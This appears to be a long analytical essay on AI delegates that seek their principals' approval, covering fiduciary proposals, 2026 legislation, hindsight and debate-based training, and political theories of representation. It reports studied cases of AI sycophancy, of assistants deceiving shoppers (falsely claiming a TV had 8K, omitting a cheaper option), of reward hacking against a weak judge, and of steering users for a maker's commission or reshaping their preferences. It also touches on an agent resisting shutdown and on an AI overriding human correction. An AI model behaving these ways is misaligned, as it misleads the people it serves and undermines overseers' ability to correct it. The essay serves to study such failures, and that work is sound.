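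Whether flattery breaches the duty of loyalty depends on who benefits from it. A delegate has little use for a good rating, but its maker benefits if praise keeps the customer subscribed. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that companies design conversational agents to prolong engagement, and that telling users they are mistaken could reduce their satisfaction in the short run. A company that knowingly let its delegate flatter customers to retain them would be putting its revenue ahead of their interests. That seems as disloyal as taking a secret commission, though the money comes from the customers themselves and courts might treat it differently.

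If the company did not know, the failure would be closer to carelessness. Most developers now know that training on ratings can produce sycophancy, so a company that sold a personal adviser without testing for it would struggle to show it had taken proper care.

Whether the breach is classified as disloyalty or lack of care affects what the tenant could recover. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, a disloyal provider could have to compensate the user and also give up its illicit profits and perhaps its fees. A claim for lack of care normally requires proof of a loss. To prove that she lost 100 a month, the tenant would have to show what her landlord would have accepted. The best evidence of that is probably the delegate's record of the negotiation, which the company holds.

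The duties are less helpful if the delegate has changed what she wants. If it praised quick settlements over several renewals, she might agree to 1,250 even after hearing about the hint, and her consent to the rent would be informed. Candor could still require the delegate to tell her how it had encouraged her preference for quick settlements, and loyalty would forbid it to encourage that preference for its maker's gain. If it had acted in good faith, a court would have to decide whether the new preference was in her best interests, which may require a theory of what is good for her.

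### Who would owe the duties

An AI agent cannot owe legal duties, because it has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. The main proposals therefore put the duties on companies, but they differ on which companies should owe them and what their legal basis should be.

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, want Congress to make fiduciaries of both the developer that trains an agent's underlying model and the deployer that offers the agent to users. They think courts are unlikely to do this under existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They base their proposal on the American pensions law of 1974, which imposes fiduciary duties on a company only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A company would owe loyalty only when its agent acted with authority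 that a user had delegated to it, and only within the scope of that authority. The new duties would apply first in sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar ones.

They propose four obligations:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
2. Do not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
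3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use.
4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The second obligation covers the $450 purchase. None of the four clearly covers a delegate that flatters its principal for a rating, although the general duty to act in her best interests might. The third could have a large indirect effect because it would require consent for uses that include training models, so a company might need the tenant's informed permission before training on her conversations and their ratings. She would then know about the training, but the ratings would be no better a guide to her interests.

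In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks thinks courts can begin applying fiduciary duties to AI without new legislation. He starts from Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain's proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", which never took hold in law. He argues that it failed because platforms lack a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and the user vulnerability that comes with trust. AI systems that companies market as advisers, therapists or companions have all three.

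Marks argues that a court should look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. A system's statements can create a fiduciary duty, for example if it tells the tenant that it is looking after her interests, and the deployer would then be responsible. The duty of loyalty would forbid taking kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance, and companies could not disclaim it in standard terms of service.

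The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that agency law will apply to these companies, while Marks relies on the courts' broader practice of recognizing fiduciary relationships in new situations. But courts can do that only when someone brings a case. A user whose AI therapist betrays her trust may well sue, but hardly anyone will sue over $25 they don't know they lost, so the case for legislation is stronger for small, unnoticed losses.

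Erickson treats fiduciary duty mainly as a design principle. He argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it makes a conversational agent seem like an understanding adviser. If payday lenders had paid a platform, its agent would have to disclose this when a user asked about small-business loans, perhaps at the top of the message. The agent would also admit uncertainty and gently challenge the user's impulses, and the company would put the user's interests ahead of engagement. Of these proposals, this one deals most directly with sycophancy. But the paper is short and deliberately provocative, and Erickson does not test whether people would keep using such an agent.

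Erickson also considers the objection that a fiduciary agent would be overbearing. If a user asks which vape to buy, an agent concerned only for her health might refuse to answer. He thinks the agent should warn her about the risks but still answer, as a responsible adviser would. He leaves open where it should draw the line.

### Why the usual controls work poorly on software

Employers and clients usually control agents by giving them incentives, monitoring them and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that all three work less well on AI agents.

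A share of the profits can motivate a human broker, but not necessarily software. Developers could try to give the software a financial stake of its own, but this would create the conflict of interest that fiduciary law is meant to prevent. AI agents also often fail because they are not competent at a task, which better incentives would not fix. Training on ratings, which Kolt does not discuss as an incentive scheme, is probably the closest equivalent to paying an agent for results.

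People can't monitor agents that take thousands of actions faster than anyone can read them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may share the same faults. But Kolt sees some advantages of AI agents over human ones. Developers can make AI agents record their actions in detail, and researchers can experiment on them. For instance, researchers could repeat the shopping task without the seller's deal and see whether the agent still paid $450.

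Punishment has the same problem as incentives, because software does not fear fines, prison or a bad reputation. If developers made an agent value its own freedom so that threats would work, it might resist being shut down. Penalties therefore have to fall on the company, which then has to change the software.

### Objections and replies

Some critics say loyalty makes no sense for software because it has no intentions, and that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson replies that this software, unlike a hammer, advises people on every part of their lives, and that the duty would fall on the company anyway. Marks adds that the law can judge conduct by objective standards, without asking what the software intended.

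*Agents Aren't Agents* makes a more serious version of this objection, arguing that legal liability cannot discipline a model directly. The paper imagines a literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agent defames rival authors while promoting a client's manuscript. LitAI has a strong incentive to stop this and spends money on monitoring, but it may still fail because nobody fully understands how to control such models. This is a good reason to doubt that a legal duty would end flattery, but a much weaker reason to doubt a ban on secret commissions, because a company can stop taking commissions no matter how unpredictable its model is.

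It may also be unclear who should be liable. One company trains a model, another hosts it, a third adds prompts and tools, and the user gives it instructions. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the resulting system cannot give any one of them undivided loyalty. The paper doesn't recommend aiming for undivided loyalty, because an agent that obeyed only its user might help her commit fraud.

Human fiduciaries, however, must also refuse illegal instructions, and this does not make them disloyal. The harder problem is proving whose instruction or training caused the $450 purchase. Making every company in the chain liable could punish some that had little control over the result. Kolt suggests presuming that an agent was disloyal unless someone can explain how its actions served the user. This would help users considerably, since the companies have the records and users do not.

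A delegate's loyalty to its principal can also harm other people. Kolt warns that an agent running an online business for its user might discriminate unfairly on price or buy goods that do great environmental damage. Two users' interests may also conflict if, for example, the tenant and her landlord both use delegates from the same company, which puts the company on both sides of the negotiation. A human agent in that position would normally need consent from both of them. Kolt raises a similar case of a buyer and a seller but does not say how companies should handle it.

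Companies also have duties to their shareholders. Legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, whom Kolt quotes, wrote that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction". Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and finance companies already manage this conflict, and that duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. This shows the conflict is manageable when the law states clearly which duty comes first.

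Legal remedies often come too late or not at all, because users rarely discover a hidden breach and each loses little. Suppose a seller pays a shopping agent's maker $10 per sale, and one buyer in 50 finds out and recovers her $25 loss. The company then pays out an average of 50 cents per sale and keeps $9.50. If it also had to give up the $10 in each discovered case, it would lose only another 20 cents per sale. To remove the profit, each discovered case would have to cost the company at least $500, or somebody would have to find the cases that buyers miss.

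Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough. They would require companies to report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, including cases where an agent caused financial damage. This would help with damage that the company notices and is willing to report. A regulator would probably have to inspect contracts and records itself to detect a hidden deal.

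### Bills and rules in 2026

The American proposal closest to a fiduciary standard is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 for comment before formally introducing it. According to the draft's summary, quoted in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, an agent with access to a user's most sensitive data "must behave in fiduciary-like manner". In August, Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote that the bill was still a discussion draft with an uncertain future in the Senate.

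The draft covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user authorizes to deal with a large online platform for her. According to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*, a large platform has more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Such platforms would have to let users bring their own agents, which some companies now block. Agents could not sell personal data or reuse it for advertising or profiling. The rules presumably would not cover a delegate that negotiates a lease by email with a private landlord.

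*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that the draft would also prohibit "double agents", assistants that secretly work for the platform at the user's expense. A customer who used Alexa to shop on Amazon would have a right to an agent that acted in her interests, not Amazon's. The prohibition should cover the $450 purchase if a platform's own assistant made it.

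The draft less clearly prohibits flattery. Genasci Smith and colleagues quote it as prohibiting conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but it defines that agent as software, and software rarely benefits from anything. A court would probably count benefits to the provider, but it would then have to decide whether good ratings and loyal customers qualify.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that a separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care differs from a duty of loyalty because a company could take great care to prevent dangerous accidents and still accept commissions from sellers.

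Some existing rules cover parts of the problem. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines require people who endorse products to disclose connections that might affect their credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory apply to AI agents, but it is unclear how the FTC would enforce them. The 2024 FTC cases they cite concerned false or exaggerated claims about AI products, not conflicts of interest. The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars designated platforms from favoring their own products. Its AI Act regulates systems according to their intended use, so it could fail to cover an agent that picks the seller paying a commission without telling the user. Colorado repealed its broad AI law in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one focused on transparency.

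Goodman doubts that the conditions for Warner's draft to work exist yet. Users would have to be able to understand what their agents do, and the agents would have to be able to identify each user's particular interests.

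## Asking for approval later, or with better information

A legal duty gives a company a reason to build a loyal delegate but doesn't specify how to train one. The least drastic training methods keep approval as the target but change the conditions under which people give it. A principal can rate her delegate later, when she knows how things turned out, or with help from someone who has checked its work. Developers can also write down what a model should do when honesty would make people approve of it less.

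### Rating after the consequences

Suppose the tenant gives her delegate a 9 for renewing at 1,250. Two months later, a neighbor with an identical flat mentions that he pays 1,150, and she would now give it a 4. The blunt delegate that got her 1,150 would have earned a 6, and the neighbor's news gives her no reason to lower that rating. If developers train on her first rating, the expensive lease scores 3 points higher than the cheaper one. If they train on the second, it scores 2 points lower, so training pushes the delegate toward the lower rent.

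Her second rating is hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing an act's consequences or a simulation of them. It helps only if she learns the neighbor's rent. If the probability of that is p, the expensive lease's average rating is 9 − 5p, which is lower than 6 only if p is above 0.6. The developer would also have to wait months for each rating, and some people would suffer the bad results first.

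To avoid this, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences. They argue that someone who rates advice as soon as she hears it has to predict how it will turn out, and that the adviser's own words influence her prediction. An adviser can therefore raise its rating by making her too optimistic. Their method works like this:

1. A customer talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy.
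2. A language model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution she needs.
3. An evaluator looks at the conversation and the result, does the same for another store's assistant, and picks the better service.
4. The developers train the assistant on these choices in the usual way.

The model that simulates the result does not need the conversation as input. Its predictions may be wrong, but the assistant can't make them more favorable by praising a product.

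### The shopping experiment

In the main test, the customer needs a particular feature and prefers a low price. She chooses among three products, and only the assistant can see their full details. Her true score is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any product with the feature divided by the price she paid.

In one example, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. A third cost $1,010, but its listing didn't include the resolution. Buying the $1,860 set would score 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told her that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and she bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

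Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on either immediate ratings or hindsight ratings. With immediate ratings, one model's average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true score was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and the true score rose to 0.18. The true score was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, much weaker model simulated the results.

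They then tested the assistants on 200 people, each of whom made one purchase decision. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

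People liked the two assistants about equally before they knew the result, so a test like the one in which users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o would not have shown which assistant was worse.

A larger Llama model, rather than people, supplied the training ratings. In a separate check, its preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a very small sample. The participants in the main study also shopped for imaginary products, so none of them experienced the consequences of a bad purchase.

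A more serious limitation for the tenant is that the evaluator usually had only partial hindsight. It learned about the product the customer bought, but not the ones she passed over. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant told her about one for $950 and left out another for $770. She bought the one she was told about. With partial hindsight, the evaluator would have learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper one was available.

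The tenant could also live happily in her flat for years without learning that she overpays. Liang and colleagues also tested full hindsight, in which the evaluator sees everything. To give the tenant full hindsight about the lease, the simulation would have to include the neighbor's rent or the landlord's lowest price. If the simulation used 1,250 as the going rate, the tenant's rating would stay at 9.

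### How long to wait

Many consequences take longer to appear than a missing feature does. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that assistants that satisfy users now may harm their thinking skills, relationships, emotional well-being and sense of agency over time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting users' judgments over longer periods, because a single early rating can mislead when consequences are delayed. But companies rarely measure long-term outcomes, and Anderson and colleagues point out that these are hard to turn into the frequent signals that training needs.

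Liang and colleagues prove that ratings get closer to the ideal as the evaluator sees further ahead. Suppose each month counts γ times as much as the month before, and the value of a month can vary by at most D. If the evaluator sees N months of consequences, the months she doesn't see can change her comparison of two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and D is 1, this is 9 for an immediate rating, about 2.5 for a rating after one year, and about 0.7 for a rating after two years.

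The proof assumes that her preferences stay the same. A delegate that serves her throughout those months may cause a preference shift, and then the person who finally gives the rating wants something else. Suppose that each month the tenant has a 10% chance of learning her neighbor's rent, and the delegate has a 5% chance of persuading her for good that the rent doesn't matter. If these are independent, the chance that she knows about the rent and still cares about it after t months is

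(1 − 0.9^t) × 0.95^t.

The chance that she both knows and cares is 23% after three months, peaks at 39% after about eleven, and falls to 27% after two years and 15% after three. If she rates the expensive lease 4 when she knows and cares, and 9 otherwise, its average rating is still about 7 at the peak. The cheaper lease earns a 6, so in this example no waiting period would make training favor it.

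Simulation can avoid this problem, because developers can show today's tenant several years of consequences at once and the delegate has no time to change her. This works only if she does the rating herself. If the developers also simulated how her wants would change, and asked the simulated future tenant for the rating, the delegate would again gain by persuading her. Liang and colleagues did not test changes in preferences. Another drawback of relying on today's tenant is that she may reject changes she would later be glad of, as Diana did on the couch.

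Hindsight also conflicts with MONA, which relies on approval given before the results are known. If a delegate got the tenant a low rent by lying to her landlord, she might rate the delegate highly in hindsight unless the simulation revealed the lie. A developer could ask her both whether she would have approved of the act in advance and whether she is happy with the result.

### Help from a second system

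A principal can also learn more before she gives her first rating. Another AI system could check the delegate's work for her, and developers could then train the delegate on her better-informed ratings. Whether this helps depends heavily on what the second system shows her.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. They gave some of the raters help from an AI fact-checker, and looked at the cases where the fact-checker was least confident. Seeing search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71% to 79% where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better where the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong. In a later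 round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and raters who saw everything, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence in it, were less accurate than those who had no help.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same danger in a wider set of tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans. They helped raters in two ways, by offering three possible answers with reasons and by splitting a question into smaller ones that a model had mostly filled in. On questions the model got wrong on its own, the accuracy of groups of three raters fell from about 36% to 21% with the first kind of help and 22% with the second. It rose on questions the model got right, so average accuracy barely changed. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. Even so, a developer who looked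 only at average accuracy would miss that raters were correcting fewer of the model's mistakes, and correcting those mistakes is the main reason to ask people at all.

A second opinion is also less useful if it comes from a similar source. In the same study, the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, two models from different companies, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the errors of people and a model. If the tenant's delegate is wrong about her lease, another company's model may well be wrong in the same way, and asking a few friends might be more useful.

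### Debate and critics

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell which of two claims about an unfamiliar technology was true. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%. With a single adviser who argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, accuracy was about 50%. This adviser is much like a delegate that defends a lease it chose for its principal.

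The people who read debates started below chance, so they ended only modestly above it. They did best when Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. A developer could use such a panel in training, but the tenant usually has to judge alone. Debate's effect on AI judges varied widely. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72% to 48%.

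A full debate may be unnecessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that one independent critique gave AI judges most of the benefit of a full debate on programming and logic problems. The critique helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked much less after the critique.

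These studies tested judgments, but a delegate in training would also adapt to whoever judges it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. They then trained the same model to play the critic as well. If the judge gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so it gained by exposing mistakes. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

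The critic also had an incentive to win even when the solution was correct. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance with limits of up to 150 words, though they worry that this leaves too little room for careful arguments.

The best critic for the tenant would read the delegate's correspondence and quote the message in which the landlord hinted at 1,150. She could check the quotation in seconds and wouldn't have to trust the critic's opinion of the lease. This would reveal what the delegate concealed wherever a record exists. It wouldn't help if the hint came in an unrecorded phone call, or if the delegate had already taught her not to care about the rent.

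### Written norms

Principals may still prefer flattery when they know the facts, so developers also give their models written rules about flattery. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has a crucial role in training Anthropic's Claude models. Training on such a document can favor an answer that users would rate lower.

Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter people, or encourage them to use it or rely on it in ways that don't serve their genuine interest. It may let people rely on it if they would endorse doing so on reflection. The tenant would presumably endorse leaving her rent negotiations to a delegate, but she might not endorse asking it after every quarrel whether she was right. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, describes telling people hard truths kindly as a way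 of caring for them.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for how models should behave. Under the February 2025 version, a model should not agree to everything and may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI wanted its models to be "a firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise.

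OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that early tests of how well models followed the Spec showed both progress and room for improvement. The Spec's rule against flattery was already in place when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o about two months later. A written rule has little effect if other parts of training reward breaking it and nobody checks the result.

Anthropic likewise acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Its test of personal guidance found sycophancy in 9% of conversations. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The passage Willison quotes also gives a rate of 38% for conversations about spirituality, where there are often no agreed facts.

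These are a company's figures for its own model, and the criteria cover flattery but not reliance. Testing for unhealthy reliance would be harder, because a transcript rarely shows whether someone would, on reflection, endorse her dependence on the assistant. Researchers would have to ask her, preferably after she had spent some time without it. They would also need to decide what to conclude if she said she was happy to depend on it but her friends thought she was worse off.

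## Whether correcting approval-seeking requires judging human values

If a user is happy to depend on her assistant and her friends think she is worse off, a developer who sides with either of them is taking a view about what is good for her. The same problem seems to come up whenever someone tries to correct a delegate for approval-seeking. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. A delegate that follows its principal's approval can satisfy her by deceiving her or by changing what she wants.
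2. A delegate that corrects for this has to decide which of her approval counts.
3. To decide that, someone has to judge what is good for her.
4. Developers used approval in the first place so that nobody would have to make such judgments.

If all four steps are true, developers must either accept delegates that can gain by deception or give up the main reason for training on approval.

The experiments on hidden errors and vulnerable users support step 1 well, but step 4 is weaker. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that paid raters usually judge whether an output is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally like it. Whoever chose those criteria made a judgment about values before the first rating. (A user's thumbs-up is different because it comes with no criterion.) Developers also use ratings because it is easier to recognize a tactful letter than to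 define one. That reason still holds even if someone has to decide which ratings to trust.

Most of the dispute is therefore about steps 2 and 3, and several proposals try to avoid the judgment or keep it small.

### Approval on reflection

A delegate could count only the approval its principal would give after thinking things over. This rules out approval won by deception. Someone still has to decide how long the principal thinks, what she learns and in what order, even though this approach seems to leave the judging to her.

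The tenant in her mother's old flat, which costs more than she can safely afford, might decide to leave after an hour with her bank statements, but decide to stay after a week that included a visit from her sister and a box of old photographs. Both decisions would come from reflecting on true information, so a designer who chooses how long she reflects, and on what, may also be choosing what she decides.

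Christiano accepts part of this in the discussion below *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). He wants an AI system to follow a person's "preferences-on-reflection", and concedes that nobody has a definition of these to check against. The person's reflective self might even be selfish and hold values opposed to her present ones. He still thinks some process of reflection is the best method we can hope to find, because any better idea could become part of the process. This may well be right, but the designer still needs a way to choose the process.

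Christiano also argued that if the system understands people well and is realistic about its own errors, we should expect it to be right on average when it rejects a person's correction. A reader objected that people change their minds when they reflect, so a delegate that acts on what its principal would think afterward will often displease her now. Christiano answered that her "actual preferences" are what matter, since she would rather have a system that satisfies those than any other kind. A very capable delegate may well be right on average about those preferences, but her ratings would not confirm it, because she would rate the delegate lower whenever it displeased her.

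He also has a good argument that some appeal to reflection is unavoidable. A principal may want to stay in control of her affairs, but she can't always tell whether she is. If a delegate relied only on her current beliefs, it could satisfy that desire by making her feel in control.

### What she wanted originally

Following what someone wanted before the delegate could influence her seems to require no theory of what is good for her. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food.

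A rule that favors original wants would have the assistant refuse Alice's request for fast food. But if she had started using the assistant a year earlier, before her health problems, her original want might have been the fast food. Someone has to choose the date at which her wants count as original, and that choice determines which of her wants override the others.

The assistant could instead add up what Alice wants at different times. Suppose that the Alice who made the rule prefers refusal by 4 points, and tonight's Alice prefers the fast food by 6. If the assistant counts both equally, it places the order. If it also counts tomorrow's Alice, who will wish by 3 points that it had refused, refusal wins by 7 to 6. The result depends on whether the assistant counts versions of Alice who no longer exist or don't exist yet. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that such sums ignore what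 makes these moments parts of one person's life. Alice presumably thought of her rule as a commitment, but adding up her wants treats it as one more preference.

Relying on a person's original wants also risks lock-in. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot is scored by what a user wanted at the start, so it encourages the unhealthy patterns of thought he endorsed then.

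### Rules against manipulation

Another approach is to count all of a principal's approval except what the delegate got by manipulating her. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, separates legitimate changes in people's values from illegitimate ones, and argues that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate kind nor prevent the legitimate kind. The second requirement matters because a delegate can control what its principal wants without trying to persuade her of anything. The tenant's delegate would be doing this if it kept her away from a friend who might persuade her to move.

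Lies are easy to rule out, but the delegate could change what the tenant wants without lying. It could truthfully remind her every week that quick settlements save time and that landlords remember pleasant tenants. A plausible test of legitimacy is how far the person directs the change herself. A smoker who asks for help to stop wanting cigarettes is directing the change, but the tenant isn't, because she doesn't know that her delegate is trying to change her mind.

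To pass this test, the delegate would have to tell her what it was doing, give her the case for hard bargaining as well, and make it easy for her to stop the reminders. Nobody would have to decide whether a low rent is better for her than a quick settlement. This is a real advantage, but the test still contains value choices:

- It puts a person's control over her own wants ahead of how well her life goes, and not everyone would.
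- It doesn't settle Alice's case. She freely chose the rule and she freely chose to drop it, so the assistant has to frustrate one of her choices.
- It applies only to changes that the delegate causes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that people's wants also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. If the tenant has learned from years of bad landlords not to ask for repairs, a delegate that merely avoids manipulating her will not ask for them either.

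The same paper describes a design that might remove one incentive to manipulate without anyone defining manipulation. As in the example of the three renewals, a delegate that adds up its scores under whatever instructions are in force can gain by talking the tenant into asking for speed. Under the proposed design, the delegate would prefer one course of events to another only if she gave the same instructions at the same times in both. It would still prefer a lower rent to a higher one while she was asking for a low rent. But it would have no preference between a future in which she keeps asking for a low rent and one in which she starts asking for speed, so it would have no reason to steer her toward either.

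The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to build this at scale. The design also seems to leave two gaps. A delegate that is indifferent to what she asks for has no reason to manipulate her, but it also has no reason to avoid changing her by accident. And the design doesn't protect her if she keeps asking for "a fair rent" while the delegate's remarks gradually raise the figure she considers fair, because her instruction hasn't changed. To close the second gap, a designer would have to specify which changes in her thinking count as a new instruction.

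### The norms of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* doesn't rely on this design. Its main proposal is that an AI system should follow the norms of its role instead of the preferences of its user. For a system with one task, these are the standards for doing that task well. For a general assistant, they are the standards of a good assistant, and the paper suggests some:

- It does not assume that it knows what a person prefers, or that what she prefers in one part of her life holds in another.
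- It recognizes that some options can't be ranked. It helps her make an informed choice and doesn't claim to know which is best.
- It gives her values priority over her immediate requests, and lets them grow and change without manipulating her.
- It respects other people. If she wants to hurt someone out of anger, it may try to dissuade her, and it may refuse to help.

This proposal handles the case of the mother's flat better than the others do. A delegate that has to maximize something would need to weigh the tenant's savings against her attachment to the place, even if she has no settled view. A good assistant could set out what she would lose by staying and leave the decision to her. But people also use delegates to avoid making decisions. If the landlord wants an answer by Friday and she has told the delegate to deal with it, the delegate can't stay neutral, because she may lose the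 flat if it does nothing.

The argument at the start of this section applies to this proposal too. Someone still has to make value judgments, but the aim is for people to make them in public and in advance. The paper suggests that society will have to decide collectively what good assistance is. So far, companies have mostly decided this themselves, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

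### Instructed representatives and trustees

Political thinkers have long disagreed about a similar choice, whether representatives should follow their constituents' instructions or act as trustees, who follow their own judgment of the people's good. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) notes that instructions were common in the eighteenth century, for example in the American states before the Constitution of 1787. Burke rejected instructions because he thought that a representative who gave up his judgment for his constituents' opinion would be failing them. George Clymer, who took part in the Constitutional Convention, agreed, writing that a representative is appointed "to think for and not with his constituents".

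Burke's position is attractive if the representative knows more than his constituents and wants what is good for them. A simplified case shows how much depends on the second condition. Suppose that the popular act, the one the principal would choose herself, is right 60% of the time. An independent agent is right 90% of the time if it shares her aims and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the chance that it shares her aims is s, it will be right with probability

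0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.

This is more than 0.6 only if s is above 0.625, so she should prefer the independent agent only if she is more than 62.5% confident that it shares her aims. If the popular act were right 80% of the time, she would need to be more than 87.5% confident. The same skill that makes the agent useful would make it dangerous if it did not share her aims.

### The politician and the judge

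Maskin and Tirole's own model adds elections. An official makes two decisions, each between a popular act and an unpopular one. The popular act is right with probability p, and the official always knows which act is right. With probability π she shares the voters' aims, and otherwise she wants the opposite of what is good for them. A "judge" keeps her post whatever she decides, while a "politician" has to win an election between the two decisions.

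A judge does better than voters deciding for themselves if π is greater than p. How well a politician does depends on how much she wants to stay in office and on whether voters find out before the election if her first decision was right. The table gives the average number of right decisions out of two, using the paper's formulas with p at 0.6 and π at 0.7.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of two |
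|---|---|
| The voters | 1.20 |
| A judge | 1.40 |
| A politician who mainly wants to keep office, and voters learn nothing | 1.30 |
| A politician who mainly wants to get her way now, and voters learn nothing | 1.44 |
| A politician who mainly wants to keep office, and voters probably learn the truth in time | 1.70 |

If voters learn nothing and the politician cares most about office, she picks the popular act first regardless of what she believes. Voters learn nothing about her from that choice but reelect her, and she then does as she likes. This averages 0.6 + 0.7 right decisions, which is worse than having a judge. A politician who cares more about the decision doesn't pander, so voters can infer something about her aims from her choice. If voters are likely enough to learn the truth, even a politician with the wrong aims makes the right first decision to keep her job.

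A company that wants to keep its subscribers is in much the same position as a politician who wants to keep office. When a delegate buys shoes, the customer soon knows if they are the wrong size, so her approval is a useful check and nobody needs to second-guess it. When the delegate negotiates a lease, she may never find out whether it did well, and Maskin and Tirole's model predicts pandering. They also find that a politician has less reason than a judge to pay for research into which act is right, and benefits more from spending the money on opinion polls. Similarly, a delegate trained on ratings gains more from studying its principal than from studying her landlord.

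In the model, independence is therefore more desirable where people know little, facts are hard to find and results are slow to appear. But slow results also make it harder for a principal to find out whether an independent delegate shares her aims. She would have to rely on something other than its record with her, such as tests by outsiders.

The model does not remove the need to judge what is good for people, either. It defines the right act as the one voters would favor if they were fully informed, which is the informed-preference account of interests. So if the delegate has changed the tenant's tastes, the model gives no basis for deciding whether to judge an act by her old tastes or her new ones.

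Some evidence also suggests that current AI systems make biased trustees. *From Delegates to Trustees* reports that language models rely more heavily on their own default biases when they reason about people's short- and long-term interests. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of sharing a typical principal's aims but only a 50% chance of sharing an unusual one's. In the simplified case, it would be right 82% of the time for the typical principal and 50% for the unusual one. The unusual principal would do better getting the popular act, which would be right 60% of the time. If many people's delegates made this change, power could also shift to the companies that supply the models, and the same mistake could harm many people at once. The paper recommends that systems at least tell their users when they are acting as trustees.

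### Respecting a principal's mistakes

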